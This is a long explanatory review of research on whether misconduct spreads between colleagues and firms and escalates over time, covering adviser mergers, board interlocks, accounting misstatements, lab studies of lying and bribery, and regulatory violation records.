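An ideal experiment would assign advisers to new colleagues at random. Dimmock and coauthors instead studied mergers between advisory firms, which give advisers new colleagues they did not choose. The 2015 version of the paper explains the method with a hypothetical example.

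Suppose a firm with branches in Boston and Chicago buys another firm with branches in the same two cities, and the branches in each city merge. Suppose also that the buyer's Boston advisers have a history of misconduct and everyone else at both firms has a clean record. After the merger, the purchased firm's Boston advisers work with offenders, while its Chicago advisers get new colleagues with clean records. The researchers ask whether the Boston group then commits more misconduct than the Chicago group.

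Both groups worked for the same employer and went through the same merger. If the purchased firm sought a buyer because of its poor reputation, that affects both groups equally. The comparison could still mislead if firms chose merger partners based on which branches would combine, and those choices were related to misconduct. This seems unlikely for most mergers, which involve whole companies.

The study covers 483 mergers from 1999 to 2011 and measures misconduct in the three years before and after each one. It defines misconduct as a customer complaint that the customer did not withdraw and arbitrators did not dismiss. These complaints are usually about unsuitable investments, unauthorised or excessive trading, or misleading information.

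An adviser's own record was by far the strongest predictor. Of the advisers with misconduct in the three years before a merger, 15.19% had more in the three years after it, about nine times the 1.65% rate among the others. The raw odds ratio is about 10.7, but the study's main model, which adjusts for the firm, the adviser's colleagues and other characteristics, implies a ratio of about 4.2. Part of the raw difference therefore seems to reflect where and with whom these advisers worked.

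New colleagues mattered too. The following table shows how many advisers with no misconduct in the three years before the merger offended in the three years after it. A high rate means that more than 1.14% of the colleagues had recent misconduct.

| | New colleagues with a low rate | New colleagues with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old colleagues with a low rate | 1.51% | 2.42% |
| Old colleagues with a high rate | 1.99% | 2.41% |

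Dimmock et al. compared advisers from the same firm in the same merger and adjusted for other differences. They found that joining colleagues with a high rate of misconduct made an adviser about 38% more likely to offend. Only 1.8% of all advisers in the study offended after a merger, so this increase means fewer than one extra offender per 100 advisers over three years. Recent misconduct by the new colleagues seemed to matter more than old misconduct, since the increase was only about 21% when the researchers counted offences from the colleagues' entire careers.

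The researchers then ran a placebo test to see whether their method would find an effect where none existed. They randomly assigned each adviser to a branch within the same merged firm and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. The average effect was almost zero, and the largest was less than half the real one. So the method itself or firm-wide conditions are very unlikely to explain the result. But the test does not show whether the people at the real branch or something else about it made the difference.

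Poor supervision is the most likely alternative explanation. Perhaps a careless manager led to both the colleagues' earlier misconduct and that of the advisers who joined their branch. The estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for supervisors who had committed misconduct themselves, but this adjustment would miss honest managers who don't check other people's work.

Another test checks more directly whether careless managers explain the effect. The purchased firm's advisers usually move into the buyer's branches, so the buyer's managers and controls probably stay in place. If poor controls were the cause, the effect should be much larger for the purchased firm's advisers than for the buyer's own advisers, whose controls hardly change. The researchers found no such difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The effect also remained when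 they compared branches of the same firm within a single county, so local customers or regulators are a less likely explanation.

About 12.5% of the purchased firms' advisers left around the time of the merger and never worked with the offenders at the new branch. If honest advisers were especially likely to quit when they faced joining a bad branch, those who remained would look worse without having changed. To check this, Dimmock and colleagues put the leavers back into the data as though they had moved to the branch where most of their old colleagues went. The estimated effect was only slightly smaller. For the leavers alone it was close to zero, as we would expect if misconduct spreads between colleagues, but there were too few leavers to be confident that they differed from the advisers who stayed.

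Two other patterns are consistent with advisers influencing their colleagues. The effect was larger when an adviser moved to a larger branch, and when the offenders there were of a similar age or the same ethnicity. People probably talk more to colleagues who resemble them, whereas a careless manager should affect everyone in the branch about equally. These differences are only marginally significant, so they add a little support to the main result but would not be convincing alone.

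Together, the tests are good evidence that advisers influence one another. But they examine one kind of misconduct spreading between people at a similar level, and do not show that a colleague's small breaches lead others to commit large ones.

### Companies that share directors

Researchers have also looked for misconduct spreading between companies. Many directors sit on more than one board, which links the companies (a "board interlock"), and they may carry practices from one company to another.

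Option backdating is a natural case to study because companies kept it secret. Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby argue in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (2009) that so many firms in such different industries are unlikely to have come up with it independently. They looked at directors because boards have the main responsibility for executives' pay. A company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company already identified as backdating. They estimate the increase at about a third of the overall probability of backdating. If 12% of companies backdated, for example, such a link would add about 4 percentage points.

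In *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion*, Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2010) studied false accounts using companies that restated their results between 1997 and June 2002. A company's odds of restating were 48% higher if it shared a director with another company that had restated in the same year or the previous two. This result alone doesn't show whether manipulation or honesty spreads, because a director who has just been through one company's restatement might insist on checking the books at another.

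The researchers therefore also looked at the earlier period, when companies were publishing the figures they later had to correct. Sharing a director with a company that was misreporting at the time roughly doubled a company's own odds of misreporting, while sharing one with a company that was not misreporting lowered them. The link was stronger when the shared director chaired the board or sat on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. In the published version, deliberate irregularities spread more strongly than errors, which also suggests that more than general carelessness was involved.

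These estimates are larger than the 38% from the mergers, but they are weaker evidence of influence. Advisers in a merger get new colleagues because two companies combined, whereas boards and directors choose each other. Cai, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Board interlocks and the diffusion of disclosure policy*, describe two ways this could mislead researchers: similar companies may attract similar directors, and managers may fill a board with people who suit their plans. An executive who intends to inflate profits, for example, has a reason to recruit a director who asked few questions elsewhere.

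If two companies share a lazy director, both may also misreport because that director failed to supervise them, even if neither company learned anything from the other. The merger study does not have this problem, because it shows that one person's record predicts what other people do.

Chiu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. The link was not especially strong when a director had moved from a company that had begun to misreport, as it should be if some directors encourage manipulation wherever they go. Nor was it stronger when the company had only recently appointed the director, as it might be if managers were recruiting accomplices. The timing of the link mattered, and the link also appeared between companies in different industries, so common industry practices cannot fully explain it. But the researchers acknowledge that the effect weakens once they account for how companies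 are matched with directors of a certain type.

Misconduct may also spread through shared law firms. According to *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?*, the odds that a company backdated options were 53% to 88% higher if its law firm had another client that did so, even after accounting for shared directors and location. The paper suggests that executives became less sensitive to the impropriety when they learned from their lawyers that other companies were backdating. Companies that wanted to backdate may also have chosen lawyers who would not object.

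## Do small misstatements grow into fraud?

Misconduct can also escalate within a company without any outside influence. Accounting is the clearest example, because overstating profit this year usually makes it harder to report a good profit honestly next year.

### Why hiding an overstatement takes a larger one

Suppose a company makes a sale in January but records it as made the previous December, so that it counts towards that year's profit. The customer is real and will pay, but the company can count the sale only once, so the new year starts one sale short. Accountants call this shortfall a reversal.

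Suppose a company truly earns 100 every year and its managers want to report 104. In the first year they book 4 early, taking it from the second year's income. That leaves 96 for the second year, so they must take 8 from the third year to report 104 again. That leaves 92 for the third year, so they must take 12 from the fourth. The amount they have to book early has tripled by the third year, even though their target hasn't changed.

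Investors usually want growth, which makes the problem worse. Reporting 104, 108 and 112 takes 4, then 12, then 24.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True earnings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steady profit: already booked the year before | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Steady profit: booked early | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Steady profit: reported | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Rising profit: already booked the year before | 0 | 4 | 12 |
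| Rising profit: booked early | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Rising profit: reported | 104 | 108 | 112 |

The amount booked early equals the cumulative gap between reported and true earnings. After n years, it is 4n if reported profit is steady and 2n(n + 1) if reported profit rises. In the rising case, it exceeds a full year's true earnings by the seventh year.

Stopping also gets harder. If the managers return to honest accounting in the fourth year, they must report a profit of 88 in the steady case and 76 in the rising one. In the rising case, investors who saw 112 a year earlier would see profit fall by about a third, although the business had not changed.

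A good second year can end the misstatement. If true earnings rise to 108, the company can absorb the 4 it booked early the year before and still report 104 without booking anything else early. A small overstatement of this kind therefore has to grow only if later profits are too low to absorb it.

Most other minor violations don't work this way, since a speeding conviction or a missing guard rail creates no shortfall in next year's accounts. Even invented sales take nothing from next year's real sales, so managers who want to report 104 can invent another 4 each year. But the imaginary customers never pay, and the unpaid bills pile up where an auditor may notice them.

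### How 49 enforcement cases began

Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, looked for this pattern in 49 companies that were the subject of SEC enforcement releases between 1996 and 2003. They read every release and used the companies' corrected accounts to work out each company's actual earnings.

Schrand and Zechman classed 13 of the cases as frauds, and they name Adelphia, Enron, HealthSouth and Tyco among them. In these cases, the SEC alleged that executives had mainly sought personal gain, through share trading or higher pay, and it made at least one executive give up the proceeds. They called the other 36 cases "misreporting". In 26 of those, the motive was to meet an internal budget or satisfy Wall Street, and in six it was to lift the share price before raising money.

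The researchers argue that the misreporting cases began with optimism. A manager might honestly underestimate how many customers will fail to pay, or might knowingly overstate profit a little, believing next year's earnings will cover it. When those earnings disappoint, the manager has to either admit the first overstatement or deliberately hide it with a larger one.

The size of the misstatements fits this account. In the misreporting cases, the median misstatement grew by 18% from the first year to the second and by 26% from the second to the third. These figures appear to measure the yearly gap between reported and true earnings, which stays at 4 in the steady example above. If the gap started at 4 and grew at these rates, managers would have a total of nearly 15 to hide by the third year. However, many cases ended before then, so the 26% figure is based on few companies.

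The 13 frauds developed differently. The typical fraud company's true profit fell by 143% in the first year, turning a profit into a loss. Its results then levelled off and began to improve, but the executives kept misstating them. If they had merely been waiting for better times to cover an early mistake, they could have used the recovery to start closing the gap between reported and true profit. Over 45% of the frauds led to at least one executive being jailed, compared with 14% of the misreporting cases.

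The evidence that the other 36 began innocently is weaker. Schrand and Zechman sorted the cases by the motive and penalties in the SEC's releases, which contain little evidence of what a manager believed in the first year. An executive can lie from the start to meet a forecast without profiting personally.

The researchers also compared the misreporting companies with others of similar size in the same industries. In the first year, true profits fell by a median of 38% at the misreporting companies and 31% at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Schrand and Zechman conclude that managers at the misreporting companies were more optimistic, not just unluckier. But if two managers face the same bad year and only one overstates the results, that manager may be more optimistic or just more willing to deceive.

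Hiring helps to show whether managers were really optimistic, because a manager who privately expects decline has less reason to take on staff. In the year before the misstatements began, the misreporting companies increased their workforces by a median of 28%, compared with 11% at the matched companies. In the first year of misstatement, 28% of the misreporting companies cut jobs, compared with 40% of the matched companies. This suggests real optimism, although a company pretending to grow might also hire to make the growth look real.

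Schrand and Zechman show how a small misstatement can become a large one. Their study's biggest limitation is that it cannot show how often this happens, because all 49 companies ended up in an SEC case. If 1,000 companies had made small, optimistic overstatements and 36 of them had ended up before the SEC, the chance of escalation would be 3.6%. If only 40 companies had made such overstatements and the same 36 had ended up there, the chance would be 90%. The study would have included the same 36 companies and found the same pattern either way.

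Enforcement cases also make growth look more typical than it is. The SEC has little reason to pursue a misstatement that managers quietly reversed the next year, so the ones it pursues are more likely to have grown.

### Does overconfidence explain the first step?

If optimism starts the process, overconfident executives should be more likely to start it. Schrand and Zechman acknowledge that the evidence from the 36 misreporting cases is mixed. The accused executives had lower salaries and bonuses than executives at the matched companies. In some economic models, mildly overconfident managers need less performance pay because they already expect their efforts to succeed.

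That is an indirect measure of character. The misreporting companies were younger, which might explain the lower pay. The same models predict that extremely overconfident managers get more performance pay, so the researchers could read the fraud executives' high pay as a sign of overconfidence too. More direct indicators gave little support. The accused executives did not differ clearly from the others in education or gender, and they had spent less time at their companies, although the theory predicted more.

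In a sample of 92 hardware and software companies, eight of which had SEC cases, companies were more likely to have a case if their chief executive earned far more than the next-best-paid executive. The researchers treat this pay gap as a sign of overconfidence, but it could equally be a sign of the chief executive's power over the board.

The second sample covered all industries and included 167 companies with SEC cases. Schrand and Zechman counted a company's leaders as overconfident if the company showed at least two of four signs, such as unusually heavy investment or many acquisitions. By this measure, leaders were overconfident at 61% of the companies with cases and in 47% of the yearly records of other companies. The researchers concede that weak supervision could also produce these signs. Both samples mix frauds with misreporting, so they are not a direct test of whether overconfidence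 leads to an innocent first step.

### Companies that keep beating forecasts

A company can come under pressure to exaggerate without having broken any rule. Chu, Dechow and colleagues (2018), in *Maintaining a Reputation for Consistently Beating Earnings Expectations and the Slippery Slope*, studied companies that regularly met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. They propose that success raises expectations, that executives first respond by stretching their accounts within the accounting rules, and that some break the rules when that is no longer enough.

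Companies that the SEC later accused of manipulation met or beat forecasts in about 86% of quarters in the three years before the manipulation, compared with 75% for other companies. They beat forecasts by less and less as the manipulation approached. The margin was smallest during the manipulation, which often ended with a missed forecast.

Before the manipulation began, these companies also had high share prices relative to their earnings, growing numbers of institutional investors and enthusiastic analysts. A record of beating forecasts still helped predict manipulation after the researchers adjusted for these pressures and for the chief executive's power and incentives. One explanation is that meeting the forecast becomes a goal in itself. Chu and colleagues quote an interview with Stephen Richards, the head of sales at the software company Computer Associates, who said, "My goal was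 just to get to or over that number."

These results fit the rising-profit example, where each year's target is higher than the last, but they are weaker evidence that small breaches lead to large ones. Beating a forecast is legal, and Chu and colleagues think the companies' early successes mostly came from real growth. The evidence that executives stretched the rules before breaking them is largely indirect, since shrinking margins could also mean growth was slowing while analysts' forecasts kept rising.

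The record is also a weak warning sign, because over 12 quarters the difference between 86% and 75% is little more than one extra success.

Chu and colleagues also tested overconfidence, which they measured by how long chief executives hold on to valuable share options. It was associated with manipulation when they compared manipulators with all other companies, but not when they compared manipulators with companies that were similarly likely to keep beating forecasts. Overconfidence may matter less than Schrand and Zechman's larger samples suggest, or the measure may be too crude to detect it.

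### Does each lie make the next one easier?

The need to offset reversals of earlier misstatements can push managers into larger lies, even if they feel just as bad about lying as they did at the start. Psychologists have tested a different idea, that committing a small wrong changes how people feel about committing a larger one.

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies in which people had repeated chances to cheat. In one task, participants solved puzzles over three rounds for increasing rewards, and the share who lied rose each round. The researchers attribute such increases to moral disengagement, in which people find excuses that let them behave badly and still think of themselves as good. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the researchers prevented cheating in another experiment by having participants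 think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand.

The reasoning behind that remedy draws partly on a 2011 paper co-written by Francesca Gino, a behavioural scientist who has faced allegations of research misconduct. Gino did not co-write the 2015 studies, so the allegations do not concern their data. They matter more for a 2009 paper by Gino and Max Bazerman on whether people overlook others' misconduct when it worsens gradually. Such a tendency would help explain why auditors and colleagues fail to stop a growing fraud.

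Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four of the 2009 paper's studies. Bazerman never had the raw data. He later took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025, he wrote of having "lost faith in the paper's claims". The 2009 paper is no longer good evidence that people overlook gradual misconduct, although a failed replication does not prove that anyone invented data.

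Rewards rose during the puzzle experiment, so people may have lied more in later rounds simply because lying paid more. Garrett and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016. Their participants advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money was in a jar of pennies. Exaggerating sometimes benefited the participant and sometimes the partner. The researchers estimated each lie by comparing the advice with what the same person said about the same jar when honesty earned the most.

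Over 60 rounds, the 55 participants exaggerated more and more when they stood to gain, but not when lying cost them money and helped only the partner. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that helped the partner at no cost to the participant did not clearly grow either. Self-interest therefore seems necessary for escalation, but it need not be the only motive. The lies were largest when both people gained, averaging about £13, compared with £7 when the participant gained at the partner's expense. Many executives who inflate profits could also tell themselves that they are helping shareholders.

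Garrett and colleagues also scanned the brains of 25 participants. As people repeated self-serving lies, the response to a lie of a given size weakened in areas linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. The more it weakened from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. This fits the idea that people get used to the discomfort of lying. However, it is hard to infer what someone feels from a brain signal, and the sample was small. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that the finding needed replication with more participants.

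Later experiments suggest the increase in lying is real but depends on how people are paid. Garrett and colleagues paid for one randomly chosen round. In 2015, Effron and colleagues had paid for all 20 rounds of a similar task and found no steady increase, only a jump in lying near the end. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two payment methods directly. In it, 76 students rolled a virtual die 20 times and reported the results, earning more for reporting higher numbers.

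When Wu and colleagues paid participants for one randomly chosen round, lying increased over time, as in the experiment with the jars. When they paid for every round, lying rose at first and then fell. They suggest that people stop lying once they feel they have earned enough. In two further experiments where every round counted, lying kept rising among participants who were dissatisfied with their pay, but not among those who were satisfied. All the participants in the first experiment were students who said they had come for the money, so the results may not apply to well-paid executives.

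These tasks also differ from accounting because lying about one roll of a die does not lower the next roll, so participants can return to honesty at any time without a noticeable fall in their results. Accounting misstatements grow because booking next year's income early leaves less to report next year. Executives who have done this must misstate again to hide the shortfall, even if they are satisfied with their pay and ashamed of what they did.

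### Sudden corruption

Some people commit a serious offence without working up to it. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether severe bribery is more likely when it happens gradually or all at once. Participants played the head of a construction company bidding for contracts worth $120,000 in imaginary money. They could bribe the official who awarded the contracts.

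In the gradual version, players could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in some later rounds. Those who did so could then offer a private holiday, which gave them the advantage every time. In the abrupt version, players could offer the holiday straight away. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* explains that the total cost was the same in both versions.

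Severe bribery was more common in the abrupt version in all four experiments, the first of which had 86 participants. The pattern held when players could win real money and when real people played every role. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt version, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Vice. If 20% of players bribed severely in the gradual version, for example, about 55% would have in the abrupt one.

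Players knew that the holiday was worse than the banquet, so they had not mistaken it for a harmless bribe. In Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, two of the researchers suggest that people can excuse a single bad act as a one-off more easily than a series of them. Köbis adds that people may be especially reluctant to bribe repeatedly when the decisions come in quick succession. Players made their decisions within a single game, but an accounting fraud may take years, which gives executives much more time to find excuses.

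The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that serious corruption must start small. They are much weaker evidence against using small offences as a warning sign. *Who Doesn't?*, an earlier study that used the same game, points out that in the gradual version only players who choose the smaller bribe get to decide on the larger one. Anyone who refuses the banquet is counted as not having bribed severely, including people who would have offered the holiday if they could.

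Suppose 100 people play each version. In the gradual version, 30 offer the banquet and 20 of those go on to offer the holiday. In the abrupt version, 50 offer the holiday at once. Severe bribery is then much more common in the abrupt version, as Köbis and colleagues found, yet two-thirds of the people who offer the small bribe in the gradual version go on to offer the large one. To find out whether the small bribe made them more likely to offer the large one, researchers would need to know how many of those 30 people would have offered the holiday without offering the banquet first.

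## Do a firm's regulatory violations predict false accounts?

Accounting misstatements can grow because each one creates a shortfall that the next must hide. A safety citation or product recall does not create a similar need to falsify profits. If firms that break other laws also publish false accounts more often, there must be another reason, such as a general indifference to rules, pressure to cut costs, or the firm's size.

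### Scoring a firm's record

Kedia and colleagues found 22,885 firm-years with violations between 1994 and 2011, where a firm-year is one company's record for one year. They turned these records into a single index in four steps:

1. For each year, they measured a firm's record in four areas: product safety, competition and consumer protection, labour, and the environment.
2. In each area, they ranked the firms that had violations against others in the same industry, from 1 for the lowest tenth to 10 for the highest. A firm with no violations scored 0.
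3. They added the four ranks, giving a yearly score between 0 and 40.
4. They averaged the yearly scores over the past five years, so that lasting habits would count for more than a single bad year.

For example, a firm has an index of 10 if it is in the worst tenth of its industry for labour violations every year and has a clean record otherwise. If it is in the worst tenth in only one year out of five, its index is 2.

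The ranking accounts for some industries being inspected far more often than others. But, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't account for how serious the violations were. It also gives all four areas equal weight. The environmental rank is based on toxic emissions per dollar of sales, which may be legal, rather than on violations. The index therefore measures how persistently a firm gets into trouble and in how many areas, not how much harm it does.

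### What the index predicts

The researchers used data from 1998 to 2011 to test whether the index predicted false accounts the following year. They adjusted for each firm's market value, age, profitability, growth, debt and other characteristics. The table compares a firm that is average in every respect with one whose index is one standard deviation higher.

| Sign of false accounts | Average firm | Higher index | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
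|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any restatement | 12% | 13.1% | 1.1 | 9.2% |
| Restatement of overstated profit | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| SEC enforcement | 0.44% | 0.55% | 0.11 | 25% |
| Shareholder class action | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.1 | 11.1% |

The paper's introduction gives the 12.5% figure for restatements in general, but its detailed results show that the figure applies only to restatements that corrected overstated profits. The 25% increase in SEC enforcement is the largest relative increase, but it amounts to about one extra case per 900 firm-years. The 25% figure may also be slightly too high, since the model's coefficient implies an increase of about 20%.

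However, one standard deviation is a small difference in a firm's record. The researchers used the logarithm of the index, so the comparison is between an index of about 0.5 and one of about 2.2. A single bad year in one area is enough to make that difference. Under the model, a firm with an index of 20 has about 2.1 times the odds of SEC enforcement and about 1.5 times the odds of a restatement, compared with a firm with a clean record. Even so, fewer than 1 in 100 such firms would be in an SEC case in a given year.

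Kedia and colleagues also divided firms with violations into repeat, frequent and sporadic offenders. The link between violations and false accounts was strongest for repeat offenders on all four measures. Among sporadic offenders, a worse record was associated with more restatements and class actions but not with more SEC enforcement. The estimate for SEC enforcement is imprecise, but it does not support treating an isolated small breach as a sign of fraud.

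Some violations that seem to predict false accounts may have come after the misreporting began. False accounts often cover several years, and the study counts each year separately. If a firm began misreporting in 2002 and received a safety citation in 2003, the data would show the citation as coming before the false accounts of 2004.

### Do large firms just collect more of everything?

If every shop has a 1% chance of a labour citation each year, a retail chain with 1,000 shops will receive about ten a year, while one with 50 shops will usually receive none. The larger chain ranks much worse on the index, although its managers are no less careful. It also has more complicated accounts and attracts more attention from investors and their lawyers.

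Only the environmental rank in the index adjusts for a firm's size. Firms that had violations at some point had a median market value of $250 million, compared with $86 million for firms that never had any. The main results therefore depend on the statistical adjustment for market value.

That adjustment matters a great deal for two of the outcomes. In the main model, doubling a firm's market value is associated with about 31% higher odds of SEC enforcement and 34% higher odds of a class action. Both effects are larger than that of a one-standard-deviation increase in the index. But restatements were about equally common at firms of high and low market value, so market value cannot easily explain why they were more common at firms with bad records.

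Complexity might still explain the link between violations and false accounts. A firm with 200 factories can have the same market value as a firm with a single office, but it gives inspectors more places to find violations and accountants more chances to make mistakes. The study does not adjust for the number of sites or subsidiaries.

Kedia and colleagues also paired firms that had violations with firms in the same industry and year that had none. The firms in each pair had nearly the same estimated chance of a violation, based on characteristics such as value, age and debt. In this sample of 9,731 firm-years, the index still predicted restatements and SEC enforcement, but no longer clearly predicted class actions or restatements of overstated profit.

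Some of the firms classed as clean probably had violations. The paper's list of the largest firms with no violations in the whole period includes Dow Chemical, Du Pont and McDonald's. It is hard to believe that two chemical manufacturers reported no toxic emissions for 18 years, so the paper may have failed to match some violations to the right company. These errors may not be random, since they seem to affect some of the largest firms.

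A before-and-after comparison controls for firm size more convincingly. In *Noncompliance with Non-Accounting Securities Regulations and GAAP Violations*, Choi, Young and Zhang studied firms that the SEC pursued between 2003 and 2012 for matters unrelated to accounting, such as insider trading. One was Sequenom, which had announced that its prenatal test for Down syndrome was almost 100% accurate. An employee was later found to have falsified the results, and the company's shares fell by 76%. Sequenom then restated three years of accounts because of errors.

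Choi and colleagues matched these firms with similar ones that the SEC had not pursued. Both groups had restated their accounts about equally often before the rule-breaking began, but afterwards the offending firms did so more often. If size or complexity had caused both the violations and the restatements, the difference in restatements should have existed all along. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the SEC's inquiry into the first offence may have exposed the accounting errors.

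Horne (2018), in *On dimensions of corporate misbehavior*, examined 187 cases from Violation Tracker, a database of federal penalties against companies. Most concerned harm to customers or the public. Horne compared the offenders with other firms in several ways. In one, he matched them with firms of similar market value in the same industry and year. In another, called entropy balancing, he kept all the comparison firms but weighted them so that their average characteristics equaled those of the offenders.

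Overall, firms misrepresented their finances more in periods when they also mistreated customers, employees or the public, and more still when the mistreatment was more serious. But half of Horne's eight measures rely on estimates of how far managers used their accounting discretion to change profits, which can be legal. There was also some evidence that firms that had wronged customers or employees faced fewer SEC enforcement actions than firms that had harmed the public in general. The study therefore supports a link with questionable accounting more strongly than one with proven fraud.

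### Wage theft and earnings targets

Firms may break labour law and accounting law for the same reason, most obviously the need to report a good profit. Raghunandan (2021), in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment*, tested this using wage theft, which includes paying less than the minimum wage and making employees work unpaid overtime. Unlike most federal agencies, the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division records when a violation began and ended, not just when it was discovered. The Division also told Congress in 2011 that most of its investigations were random audits, so its records depend less on who complains.

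The study covers 16,692 firm-years at large companies between 2004 and 2015, and wage theft occurred in 9.4% of them. Wage theft was 1.3 percentage points, or 13.7%, more likely in years when a company exactly met analysts' profit forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share. The increase was larger at companies that had beaten forecasts three years in a row, the kind of record that Chu and colleagues linked to later accounting manipulation.

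The amounts look far too small to explain how a company met its forecast. In years with wage theft, the median company had to pay about $12,000 in back wages and fines. A company with 100 million shares needs an extra $1 million of profit to raise its earnings by one cent a share. But inspectors visit only some sites, so the true amounts may be much larger. Head office may also have demanded savings everywhere, and some local managers may have found them by cheating their staff.

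Changes in the law also affected wage theft. Between 2008 and 2013, US appeals courts disagreed about when executives were personally liable for it. After rulings that reduced executives' liability, wage theft became 4 percentage points more likely at companies based in the affected states. After rulings that increased it, wage theft became about 2 percentage points less likely, although that estimate is less certain. Wage theft therefore seems to depend partly on executives weighing their legal risk, and not only on a fixed corporate character.

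Raghunandan then looked at financial misconduct, meaning SEC enforcement or a settled shareholder lawsuit over the company's accounts in that year or the next. The average rate was 4%, and overall it was no higher in years with wage theft. But while wage theft was going undetected, financial misconduct was 1.8 percentage points less likely than in years without wage theft. Once inspectors had caught the company, the rate was 2.1 points higher than during the undetected period.

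Raghunandan argues that companies substitute one offence for the other. Underpaying staff raises profits, so companies have less need to falsify them. Getting caught makes further wage theft riskier, because repeat offenders face closer inspection and higher fines, so some companies falsify their accounts instead. But the two effects nearly cancel out. After detection, financial misconduct was only 0.3 percentage points (7.5%) more likely than in years without wage theft. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, which is about one percentage point.

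The result also changed between versions of the study. *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarized an earlier version, in which Raghunandan reported that firms engaged in wage theft and financial misconduct at the same time. The published version found no significant link of that kind. This change is a reason for caution about the substitution theory too.

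Raghunandan also tested environmental, consumer-protection and other labour violations, including safety violations, and found that none significantly predicted financial misconduct. Kedia and colleagues mainly compare different firms, whereas Raghunandan compares each firm with itself in other years, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

Suppose one company breaks safety rules and falsifies its accounts every year, while another never does either. Comparing the two companies shows a perfect link between safety violations and false accounts, but comparing different years within each company shows no link, because neither company's behaviour changes. Raghunandan's method removes the effect of any permanent difference in size or complexity, but also of any permanent difference in honesty. The two sets of results are compatible if a bad record helps to identify which firms are more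 likely to misreport but not when they will do it.

### Pressure or culture?

Kedia and colleagues interpret their results mainly as evidence about culture. An early version of the paper, *Culture of weak compliance and financial reporting risk* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Luo, 2015), contrasts "bad barrels" with the "bad apples" that other researchers had emphasised. Some of the later paper's tests fit this view. The index still predicted false accounts after the researchers adjusted for how much the chief executive stood to gain from a higher share price. It also predicted them at firms whose chief executives had worked at more than one company, which suggests that the leader is not the whole explanation.

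However, when Kedia and colleagues added the average record of the other firms in the industry to the model, the coefficient on the firm's own record fell by about 70% for restatements and 40% for SEC enforcement. With the smaller coefficient, a record one standard deviation worse would raise the chance of a restatement by about 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.1.

The model allows for permanent differences between industries, so the industry average mostly reflects changes over time. One firm's own culture cannot explain why its accounts became less reliable as its competitors' records got worse. Possible explanations include an industry-wide slump or price war, a change in what the industry considers acceptable, or a gap in the data, since some agencies' records start much later than others.

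*The social cost of firm response to political risk* provides more direct evidence for pressure. It found that firms stole more wages when political uncertainty made them worry about running short of cash. The effect was stronger at firms that already struggled to raise money, and weaker where major customers monitored the firm.

The evidence that a firm's culture explains its misconduct is stronger when different employees commit different kinds of misconduct. *Security Code Violations, Analysts' Forecast Quality* found that analysts at financial institutions with more securities violations made more biased profit forecasts, including overly optimistic ones about companies that had recently sold shares to investors. The link seemed weaker for star analysts, who had a reputation to protect. The paper attributes the link to a shared culture that puts profit first, but it is hard to separate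 culture from pressure in such a firm, because employees who bring in business may also get the bonuses and promotions.

One of Raghunandan's tests suggests that pressure to meet a profit target led to wage theft mainly at companies that were already breaking other rules. Among companies with recent violations of other kinds, narrowly meeting the profit forecast was associated with a 3.3-percentage-point higher chance of wage theft. Among companies without such a record, the difference was only 0.1 points. Companies caught stealing wages were no more likely to turn to financial misconduct if they had such a record.

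## Do minor safety and environmental violations predict serious ones?

Safety and environmental violations might predict future injuries and spills better than they predict falsely reported profits. A missing machine guard, for example, can lead to a worker losing a finger, but it has little to do with the company's accounts.

People who treat small violations as a warning may mean that a firm will break the same rule again, that many small violations will lead to a serious one, or that people will get hurt. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a factory can fail the same inspection every year without injuring anyone, and a refinery with few citations can explode. Researchers have good evidence that some firms keep breaking rules, but much less evidence that small violations predict serious ones or harm.

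### How often do firms break the same rule again?

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, started with 23,499 inspections of US manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2002 in which OSHA cited a serious violation. They then measured how often OSHA cited the same standard again in later inspections of the same plants over ten years.

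For the median standard, inspectors found a new violation in 4% of later inspections. That figure includes many inspections that were unlikely to find one, because inspectors responding to a complaint usually check only what the worker complained about, and safety specialists rarely cite health standards. In planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, the median rate was 7.6%. The rate was above 10% for about a third of the standards, and reached 31% for a limit on dust and 36% for the general rule on guarding machines.

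The highest figures may overstate how often a plant repeats the same mistake. The general rule on machine guards covers every machine in a plant, so a plant that fixes an unguarded saw and later leaves its punch press unguarded counts as having broken the same rule twice.

These rates also don't show that a past violation predicts a new one, because the study has no comparison group of plants without a record. If inspectors found the same violations in 7.6% of inspections at those plants, the record would be useless for prediction. Plants with a record might even have fewer violations than plants that OSHA has never inspected. In earlier research that Mendeloff and colleagues review, inspectors found only about half as many violations in second inspections of manufacturing plants as in first inspections.

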